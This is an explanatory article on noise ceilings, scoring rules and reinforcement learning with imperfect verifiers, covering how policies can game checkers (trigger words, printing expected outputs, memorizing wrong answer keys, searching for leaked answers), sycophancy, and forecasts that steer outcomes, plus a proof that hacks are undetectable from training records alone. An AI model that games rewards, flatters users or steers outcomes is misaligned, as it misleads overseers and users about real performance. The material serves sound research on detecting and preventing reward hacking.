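# Training targets above the noise ceiling, and whether they push models toward gaming

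## What a noise ceiling is and how a score can exceed it

A noise ceiling is the best expected score that honest performance can reach on a task whose labels, outcomes or rewards contain chance or error. The ceiling is 100% on a noise-free task such as addition. It is lower in medical prognosis, forecasting or essay grading, often by an amount nobody has measured. Developers train models to raise a score and then keep the models that score highest, and neither step automatically stops at the ceiling. It is an open question how pressure to score above the ceiling affects a model, including whether it leads to overconfidence, flattery or the exploitation of flaws in the scoring.

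### An 80% example

For example, a hospital model might predict from a patient's record whether a biopsy will come back positive. If a large group of patients have records that look identical, and 80% of them turn out positive, a model that always answers "positive" for this group is right 80% of the time. If it answers "negative" for some fraction r of them, its expected accuracy is 0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r, or 0.8 − 0.6r. This is highest when r is zero, so no honest predictor can be expected to beat 80% on this group.

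The same limit holds when the model states a probability. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A model that says 80% has an expected log loss of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.179 + 0.322 = 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For the same model, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16. (Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that the original version of the score adds up both classes and runs from 0 to 2; on that scale the figure is 0.32.) Lower is better for both measures, so their "ceiling" is a minimum.

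### Where the noise comes from

Two different hospitals could produce these figures. In one, a fifth of the patients are negative, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the positive patients. In the other, every patient is positive, but a clerk mistakenly records one in five as negative. The clerk's errors are label noise, meaning recorded labels that differ from the true ones. The ceiling on the measured score is 80% in both hospitals, but in the second, a model that always answers "positive" is right about every patient. To score above 80% there, it would have to reproduce the clerk's mistakes.

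*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset paper on detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, gives a real example of this second kind of ceiling. Based on a listener's check of 197 clips, an estimated 97.1% of the test set's labels are correct. A model with accuracy much above that would be agreeing with labelling errors. The best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points below the ceiling.

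In the first hospital the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it remains however much data one has, because the inputs do not determine the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up the word in a dictionary. The hospital model faces both kinds of uncertainty. Its estimate of the 80% rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points after ten patients and 0.4 points after ten thousand. More patients make that estimate more precise, but they do not help the model predict which patients will be positive.

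A model that stops improving as its dataset grows may need a different kind of data, so the plateau doesn't prove that it has reached a noise ceiling. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two settings. All the training cases come from the first, where the labels are fair coin flips. In the second, one hidden bit fixes every label. No number of cases from the first setting helps predict labels in the second, but a single case from the second reveals the hidden bit.

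For classifiers, the ceiling on accuracy is one minus the Bayes error, an older term for the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. With two classes, the Bayes error equals the average, over inputs, of the smaller class probability. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) use this in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* to estimate the Bayes error without training a classifier. In the hospital example, the smaller probability is 0.2 for every patient, so the Bayes error is 20%. Developers seldom know the Bayes error for a real problem. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, warn that not knowing it can send engineers on an "impossible search" for a classifier better than the data permit. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label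 Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a benchmark for recognising emotions in text, is unavoidable for any model.

### Better inputs raise the ceiling

Suppose the hospital adds a blood test to the record. The test flags three quarters of the patients, all of whom are positive, and 20% of the remaining quarter are positive too. The overall rate is still 80% (75 + 5 patients in every hundred). But a model that sees the test can answer "positive" for the flagged patients and "negative" for the others, and be right 95% of the time. The best Brier score drops from 0.16 to 0.04 and the best log loss from 0.50 to 0.13, even though the patients are the same. A ceiling therefore depends on the information available as well as the task, and a model said to have "beaten the ceiling" may only have had inputs that the estimate left out.

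Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate when a second is added. They conclude that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Adding an input reduces uncertainty on average, but it can make a particular case harder to predict. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property that seems almost certain not to sell until one learns that it is a Park Avenue penthouse, which makes the outcome less certain. A useful input can also improve one score without changing another. Suppose a weaker blood test sorted the patients into halves with rates of 95% and 65%. The accuracy ceiling would stay at 80%, because "positive" would still be the best guess in both halves, but the best Brier score would fall to about 0.14.

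### Confidence and how to score it

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. The common summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. In the original example, a model that gives 80% for every patient has an ECE of zero, and one that gives 95% has an ECE of 0.15.

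A model can be well calibrated while using very little information. If it ignores the blood test result after it arrives and still predicts 80% for everyone, it remains perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is four times as high as the best available. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is relative to an information level.

A proper scoring rule measures both qualities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines it as a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true probability; the rule is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. For the hospital's patients, a model that states probability p has an expected Brier score of (p − 0.8)² + 0.16. The first term is error the model could remove, and the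 second is the ceiling. Stating 95% instead of 80% raises the expected Brier score to about 0.18 and the expected log loss to 0.64.

Accuracy gives no such protection, because a model that predicts 51% and a model that predicts 99% both get 80% of the patients right. A team that optimizes for accuracy can therefore end up with a badly overconfident model and not see it in the score, whereas log loss on new patients gets worse as the model becomes overconfident.

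### Reinforcement learning in brief

Much of the later training of language models uses reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of response that earn higher rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a response earns reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier is an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program against tests.

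A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each response against others that the policy gave to the same prompt. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set it out in their survey of verifier errors, the policy samples a group of responses, the verifier gives each a reward of 0 or 1, and each response then receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

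Training makes responses with positive advantage more likely. Suppose 80% of biopsies come back positive, and for one patient the policy gives four "positive" answers and one "negative". If that patient's biopsy is positive, each "positive" answer has an advantage of +0.5 and the "negative" one has −2. If it is negative, the signs reverse, and training reinforces the worse guess. Over many such patients, a "positive" answer averages +0.3 and a "negative" one −1.2, so training favors the better guess overall. The policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward, and a tiny constant in the advantage's denominator prevents division by zero in that case.

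The reward a verifier gives can differ from the reward the designer intended. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tracks the two separately as "verifier reward" and "oracle reward", or more plainly, measured reward and true reward. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Egashira and colleagues call errors random when their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Systematic errors also depend on other features of the prompt or response, such as whether the response contains a certain word.

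The policy can exploit the careless clerk's errors if the clerk always passes answers written in a certain format, but not if the clerk rolls dice afresh for each submission. In an intermediate case, the clerk rolled the dice once for each record and stored the results. These follow no rule, but a model that sees the same records many times can memorize the errors.

### Five ways past the ceiling

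Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. The term does not imply that the model intends to do this. Some definitions are narrower. For example, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for cases where the trained reward rises while the true objective falls. If the hospital reports a score above 80% on the original records, gaming is one of several possible explanations.

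A score can exceed the ceiling by luck. On a test of 100 patients, the standard deviation of the accuracy is four points, and a model that always says "positive" will score 84% or more about one time in five. On 10,000 patients, the standard deviation is 0.4 points, and an 84% score is almost impossible by chance. A developer who tries hundreds of models on the same 100 patients is more likely to get a lucky score, because some of the models will have irrelevant quirks that happen to match the outcomes. This is why Ishida and colleagues treat an error below the Bayes error as a possible sign of overfitting to the test set. Neither case is gaming, since the model has not learned a method for raising its score, and the advantage disappears on new patients.

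Memorisation means fitting the labels of particular training examples without learning a rule that applies to new ones. A model that links each record number to its result can score 100% on the patients it trained on, but on new patients it may do worse than a model that learned only the base rate. For example, if it copies the result of one arbitrary look-alike from the training set, it is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. This failure to generalise is not gaming in itself, but reporting the training score as a measure of skill is misleading.

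Leaked answers are harder to classify. The hospital's records might include a drug that doctors prescribe only after a positive biopsy, or a model's training text might contain a benchmark's questions and solutions. The leak looks like a better input, but it will be missing when the model has to make a real prediction. If the answers slipped in by accident, the test is at fault, but a policy that searches its working directory for the answer key is gaming.

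Checker errors raise the score whenever wrong responses are accepted. If the errors are random, the policy did not cause them. They become gaming once training makes the responses that trigger them more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call each wrong but accepted response a "hack" and note that the training objective depends only on the total acceptance rate, regardless of how many accepted responses are hacks. Suppose a policy begins with 70% correct responses and 10% hacks, and ends with 60% and 35%. Its measured reward rises from 0.80 to 0.95 while its true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The flaw may also lie outside the reward rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from training environments that leave loopholes open, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy.

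The last way to exceed the ceiling is to influence the person or event that supplies the label. The standard theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces the explicit statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) examines what happens when the condition fails. In one of Chan's models, the true probability drifts part of the way towards the forecast. With the hospital's numbers, a drift of 0.2 and no penalty for misreporting, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 90%. The true rate then moves from 80% to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%, perhaps because doctors who read the forecast take more tissue. The expected Brier score is 0.82 ×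 0.1² + 0.18 × 0.9² = 0.154, which is better than the 0.16 from an honest forecast. The model has exceeded the ceiling under a strictly proper scoring rule with a forecast that is eight points too high.

A forecaster that influences outcomes can improve its score while its forecasts stay accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers act on its predictions, and in the example, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the probability of a run match that forecast. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for 10% and 90% but 0.24 for 60%, so the score favours forecasts that make the outcome more predictable.

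When the label comes from a person's judgment, a model can influence it through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts sycophancy as gaming that appears after a model's release rather than during training. Influencing an outcome is not gaming when that is the task, as it is for a tutor hired to improve a pupil's exam result.

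### Three hypotheses

Training on log loss already pushes a classifier towards zero loss, far past 0.50, whatever target the developer has in mind. The target affects the model only through what developers do when they miss it. They may train for longer, try more variants and keep the best scorer, or set a reward that only a score above the ceiling can earn. A fair test varies that pressure and holds the data and the checker fixed. It should also show the side effect growing once the model can no longer improve legitimately, because a flaw in the checker can raise a model's score at any level of skill. Each of the three suspected side effects needs separate evidence.

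An overconfident model's stated confidence would rise above its accuracy on new cases as training continues. In the extreme case, called calibration collapse, confidence no longer tracks accuracy at all. Expected calibration error (ECE) alone can't identify overconfidence, because it has no sign and can also be high for an underconfident model. Overconfidence also has other possible causes. Lane reports that the usual explanation is memorisation by large models, but cites work by Bai and colleagues showing that logistic regression is overconfident even with plentiful data and few parameters. An overconfident model is therefore weak evidence about ceilings unless a comparison model, trained on the same data under less pressure, is better calibrated.

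A test for sycophancy has to vary the user's stated opinion while keeping the question the same, then measure how closely the answer follows that opinion. The hypothesis predicts that more training on human approval makes answers follow the opinion more closely and become less accurate. It also requires raters whose errors favor answers that agree with the user. Raters who only disagree with each other at random lower the ceiling but don't reward agreement with the user.

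A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere, and a policy can exploit a checker's blind spot in much the same way. The signs are that the measured reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, and that the gain vanishes when someone repairs the checker or removes the feature. Checking for this requires access to the true reward, which developers usually lack. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using tasks that have an exact verifier. It trains a four-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded copies of that verifier and also scores every response with the exact one.

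## Theory: which errors a model can learn to exploit

Pressure to beat the noise ceiling may lead a model to game the score, depending on how that pressure reaches the model and whether the errors in the score follow a pattern the model can learn.

### How a target reaches the model

The equations that update a model do not include the score developers hope for. In GRPO, subtracting a target from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, because the group's mean falls by the same amount.

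The pressure comes instead from longer runs, training to near-zero loss, reward thresholds and selection. A developer may select among separately trained models or among checkpoints (copies of one model at different stages of training).

Choosing the best of many models can produce a score above the ceiling without any learning. On a test of 500 items, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If a developer tests 100 such models and their mistakes are independent, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the average, at about 84.5%. The model with that score would still average 80% on new items. A developer who keeps testing such models until one scores at least 84% will need roughly 75 tries. With 5,000 items, the best of 100 would score only about 81.4%. Checkpoints from a single run share many of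 their mistakes, so choosing the best of them raises the score less.

Selection can also favor gaming when no gradient points towards it. Suppose that one of the 100 models has picked up a trick worth six points on this test, such as reading a feature that leaks the answer. It would average 86% and score highest about four times in five. With a trick worth two points, it would score highest about one time in ten, which is ten times its chance under luck alone.

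### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose that a verifier accepts a fraction a of the incorrect responses and rejects a fraction b of the correct ones, whatever else the responses contain. If a fraction c of the policy's responses are correct, then

expected measured reward = (1 − b)c + a(1 − c) = a + Jc, where J = 1 − a − b.

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. If the verifier accepts 10% of incorrect responses (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), J is 0.7. A policy that is always wrong then earns an average reward of 0.1, one that is right half the time earns 0.45, and a perfect one earns 0.8. More training can't raise the long-run average above 0.8 while the error rates stay the same.

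If the average over many new responses settles at 0.9 instead, and the developer measured the error rates correctly, the errors must depend on what the policy does. This can happen without gaming if, for example, the verifier was rejecting correct answers written as fractions and the policy has learned to write decimals. The false-negative rate then drops from 0.2 to zero, and a policy that always answers correctly earns 1. The worrying case is a rise in the false-positive rate, and the developer can't tell the two apart from the average reward alone.

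Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how random errors affect training with GRPO. In their simplest model, every response is either right or wrong. The average advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward. The probability p of a wrong response then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

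where η is the learning rate. When J is positive, wrong responses die out. When J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and training has no systematic direction. When J is negative, the policy learns to be wrong. For example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, a policy that is always right earns 0.5 and one that is always wrong earns 0.6. This is an exception to the rule that a policy can't exploit errors redrawn at random: if the verifier is worse than chance, wrong answers beat the honest ceiling.

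Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning but don't change its end result. A verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. The result assumes unlimited training and a policy that sometimes answers correctly at the start, since otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce. It also changes if the developer adds a KL penalty, a common term that grows as the policy's distribution over responses moves away from the starting model's. The reward and the penalty then balance while some wrong responses remain, and a noisier verifier leaves more of them.

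A policy can also learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same J. For a policy that is right 13% of the time and a J of 0.3, the gap in advantage between right and wrong responses is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives, but only 0.68 if they are all false positives, because the many undeserved rewards raise σ. Once the policy is almost always right, false negatives slow learning more. The share of wrong responses then falls in proportion to 1/t² when there are no false negatives, but only 1/t when there are some. Rad and colleagues' coding runs, which began near 13% and ended far from perfect, fit the early pattern, in which false positives slow learning more.

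Once every response is correct, the verifier in the first example still rejects a fifth of them at random, so GRPO keeps updating the policy. These updates average out to zero, so the policy may drift among different correct ways of answering but is not steadily pushed towards wrong ones.

### Errors that stay the same

The formula assumes that errors occur at random each time a question comes up, but many real errors are fixed. For example, a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time.

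Suppose the answer key for 10,000 mathematics questions is wrong for a tenth of them. For 9,000 questions the verifier is perfect and J is 1. For the other 1,000 it rejects every correct response and accepts one particular wrong one, so J is slightly negative. The average J of about 0.9 doesn't show this difference. A policy that sees each question once cannot learn which entries are wrong, so it does best by answering correctly, for an average reward of 0.9. If it sees the questions many times, it can memorize the wrong entries and raise its average reward to 1.0.

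A model should memorize such mistakes more slowly under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, which pushes a classifier towards the recorded label on every pass through the data. If the policy gives the key's wrong answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight responses has a 0.8% chance of containing it. In all other groups, every response gets zero reward and the policy learns nothing. When the wrong answer appears once in a group, it gets an advantage of +2.6 and the other seven responses get −0.4 each, so the policy may need only a few such groups to memorize it.

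A learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, also has frozen errors, because it gives a particular response the same score every time. Suppose its score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 on average, and half of that will be error. Scoring that response again with the same model gives 3.5 again, while a second reward model with independent errors would give it about 1.8 on average. Likewise, rerunning the winner of the 500-item test on the same items gives 84.5% again, while new items would give about 80%.

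A policy gains most from an error it can trigger on new prompts. Suppose a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word, and the policy uses that word in 1% of its responses. At first the false-positive rate is about 1% and J is about 0.99, so the verifier looks almost perfect. If the policy learns to use the word every time, the verifier accepts everything and J falls to zero. Egashira and colleagues therefore argue that average error rates at the start of training don't predict its outcome. They look instead at how common the trigger is at first and at its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would earn from a perfect verifier. In their training runs with injected errors, triggers associated with bad responses led to collapse if they were common at first and tended to disappear if they were rare.

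### Extreme errors and reward thresholds

Reward models score on a continuous scale, so the size of an error matters as well as its frequency. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as true quality plus error and ask whether a KL penalty stops the policy from exploiting the error. Their answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in x.

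For example, suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. The starting model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time raises average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time also gains at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. Nearly all of its responses are unchanged, so average quality barely changes. If the error had a light tail instead, with a probability of e^(−x) of exceeding x, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

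Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet are no better than it. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, true quality improves even with heavy-tailed error if the developer instead caps how much more likely any response may become. With a cap of ten, a one-in-a-billion response can't become more common than one in a hundred million.

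Kwa and colleagues also study a reward threshold, which is the closest of their models to a target score. They keep only responses whose measured reward exceeds the threshold, then raise it. If quality and error are both normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, responses that pass a threshold of 6 have an average quality of about 3.2, and those that pass a threshold of 20 average about 10. With the 1/x³ error, the averages are about 0.6 and 0.15, so raising the threshold from 6 to 20 moves the quality of the selected responses back toward the overall average of zero.

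The favorable theorems assume that quality has no upper limit, but a noise ceiling imposes one. Only a response with a positive error can pass a threshold above the ceiling. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the threshold still favors the best honest responses, because they need the smallest errors to pass. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the threshold hardly favors good responses at all. Any part of a score above the ceiling must therefore be error, but setting a target there doesn't necessarily make the underlying work worse.

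Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

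The assumption that error is independent of quality is less likely to hold than the assumption that error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but occurs only in responses within one standard deviation of average quality. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the responses that pass it come from this middle range, because only those can have large errors. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that true performance fell under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this sort is the reason, because the reward models they tested look light-tailed.

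A pass/fail reward can't have a heavy tail because it is bounded. But bounding the reward causes problems in tasks where extreme results matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards can receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a smaller one. Bounding the reward also doesn't stop wrong responses from earning full marks.

### Harmless and helpful errors

Not every reward error harms training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy trained on one prompt with exact gradients. In the basic case, where responses share no features, the policy's preference for each response changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage.

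A mistaken reward that falls below the policy's current average usually does no harm, because training makes that response less likely. The exception is when the response was actually the best one. An error on a response that the policy almost never gives is also harmless, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues prove this for responses whose initial probability is below a threshold, but the threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Training for longer, which is one way to pursue a higher score, therefore weakens the protection.

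A verifier error can even help training by keeping the policy away from mediocre responses. Suppose that the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of the first two are 1.62 and 1.42. Multiplied by the probabilities, these give growth rates of about 0.016 for the best response and 0.28 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves quickly towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the verifier mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, and the policy moves directly towards it. By the same mechanism, mistakenly giving a moderate reward to a common but bad response can stall training, even if the reward is too low for the policy to favor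 that response in the end.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, while a stricter one gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at first, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught both. But in some runs, half points worked where the stricter reward failed.

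The number of errors therefore poorly predicts how much damage they do. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and tested whether a reward model's accuracy at ranking responses predicted the improvement in true reward. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to the theory usually improved the prediction, but the correlation remained below 0.4.

### When accepted errors take over

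Moya and colleagues ask when hacks (wrong but accepted responses) become a larger share of what the verifier accepts. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. True correctness is p(1 − q). When p and q both rise, the measured reward rises, but true correctness falls if the loss from the higher q outweighs the gain from the higher p. In the earlier example, p rose from 0.80 to 0.95. With q unchanged, this would have raised correctness from 0.70 to 0.83, but q rose from 12.5% to 37%, so correctness fell to 0.60.

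The growth of q depends on how training on one kind of response affects the others. For each group of responses (correct, hacked and rejected), there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters that makes the group more likely. The ratio of hacks to correct responses changes according to

rate of change of log(hacks / correct) = p(1 − p) × (leakage + qD²)

where D is the distance between the directions for hacks and for correct responses. The qD² term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It reflects the fact that hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so at a given D a larger share strengthens the push towards more of them. Leakage is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. For example, a coding model might pass more tests by paying closer attention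 to the examples in the prompt, and the extreme form of this is to print the expected outputs without solving the problem. Negative leakage can outweigh hack bias and shrink the hacked share.

In the simplest case there is one response of each kind, and the right-hand side reduces to (1 − p) × (probability of the hack − probability of the correct response). Whichever accepted response is more common at the start becomes more likely relative to the other. Suppose the policy begins with 10% correct responses, 30% hacks and 60% rejected ones. The measured reward climbs from 40% towards 100%. Correctness first rises to about 13%, as rejected responses become less common, and then declines towards zero. Someone who checked only early in the run would see both reward and correctness improving. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all pattern among rewarded responses in their model of GRPO.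 Moya and colleagues caution that their three-response case depends on how they represent the policy, and that neural networks need not follow it.

They also prove that no one can detect the hacks from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the responses, the verifier's verdicts and everything computed from them. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with every accepted response correct in one and some accepted responses hacks in the other. Training starts from the same model, samples the same responses, receives the same rewards and makes the same updates in both, so the records are identical. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct responses.

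Detection is still possible, because knowledge of the task can rule out one of the worlds. A person who understands the problem can read the responses and see that some are wrong. A reliable estimate of the noise ceiling would also help. If at most 80% of the tasks have an honest solution and the verifier accepts 95% of responses in the long run, some of the accepted responses must be hacks, although the estimate doesn't identify which ones.

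As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses for true correctness. Their method finds the parameter change that makes the audited hacks less likely, removes the part that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows, and adds the rest to the normal update. Any probability this takes from hacks then goes to correct responses.

They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, in a task of replacing a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Correctness reached 97.2% with audits of every accepted response and 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them. They had taught the model the hack beforehand by fine-tuning it on a mixture that included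 hacked responses. The test therefore demonstrates the mechanism and shows that audits can counter it, but it doesn't measure how often models find such flaws by themselves.

The theory also makes strong assumptions: the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, the verifier never rejects a correct response, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The guarantee for the remedy also requires that the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and that the correction stays strong enough throughout training. If the verifier also rejects some correct responses, a fall in hacks no longer guarantees a rise in correctness. The argument about the training record still holds in that case, because it assumes only that the verifier is the sole source of information.

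### Forecasts that change the outcome

As in the bank-run example, a forecaster that influences an event can also lower its error by making the event more predictable. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a framework for this problem, in which the distribution of the data depends on the deployed model.

Acting on a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video service that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic, however, attracts drivers and so makes traffic heavier. The paper also describes a 1950s result by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon that if the outcome responds continuously to a published forecast, at least one forecast will still come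 true after it is published.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a deployed model's error into two parts, its error on current data and the change in error that its deployment causes. Learning reduces the first part, and steering reduces the second. Suppose half of visitors now watch a certain video. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 90% scores worse on existing data, at 0.4² + 0.25 = 0.41. But if the service responds by promoting the video until 90% of visitors watch it, the score drops to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Deployment has changed the error by −0.32, and the model has beaten the old ceiling of 0.25 with a forecast that is now accurate.

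Training on historical data would reject this model, because such training ignores the effect of deployment. Repeated retraining on the newest data doesn't search for these effects either. Perdomo and colleagues show that, if the loss is suitably curved and the population's response is weak enough, retraining settles on a model that is optimal for the data its own deployment produces. They call such a model performatively stable, though a different model might have a lower error after deployment. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several common procedures, including repeated retraining and gradient descent that ignores the forecast's influence, produce honest or nearly honest forecasts.

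By contrast, a developer who deploys several models and keeps the one with the lowest live error will favor steering, even if no one intends it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes another route to steering, in which a model trained only on historical data generalizes to influencing events once its forecasts can affect them. It warns that steering could make inflation, crime or health more predictable in ways that harm people, and notes that people are much more predictable dead than alive.

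Checking calibration doesn't reveal this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can shape outcomes and be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation between cases. For example, if whatever probability the service forecasts becomes the true probability that the visitor watches, a forecast of 50% for every visitor is perfectly calibrated, and so are forecasts of 0% for some visitors and 100% for the rest. The second set has no error, but neither set shows what visitors would have watched without the service's influence.

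Changing the scoring rule is a partial remedy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast has only limited influence on the event, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

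## Experiments with classifiers trained on noisy labels

These ideas are easiest to test on classifiers, because an experimenter can flip a known share of the training labels, train a model past the resulting ceiling, and then score it against unflipped labels.

### Networks can fit random labels

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random class. A model that doesn't memorize such labels can expect to match only 10% of them, which is the noise ceiling. An image network with about 1.6 million parameters matched 100% of the random training labels, but classified only 9.8% of new images correctly. With the real labels, the same network also scored 100% in training, but about 86% on new images. The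 training score was therefore the same whether or not the network had learned anything useful. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network matched 95% of about a million random labels.

The network took only somewhat longer to fit random labels than real ones. Zhang and colleagues note that it began to fit the random labels after several passes through the data, which was possible because the labels stayed the same on each pass.

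The experiments also included partial noise, in which each image had a fixed probability of being given a random class. The networks still fitted every training label, but their error on new images rose steadily with the amount of noise, so at intermediate levels they learned the remaining signal and memorized the exceptions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the networks' ability to fit random labels is a puzzle for classical learning theory. If networks could express only fairly simple rules, a low training error would be evidence of a real pattern, and random labels would produce a high training error.

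Networks learn the signal and the noise at different speeds. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for one pass through the data from each of 100 starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong, whereas random inputs were all about equally hard, as one would expect if the network had to fit them one by one.

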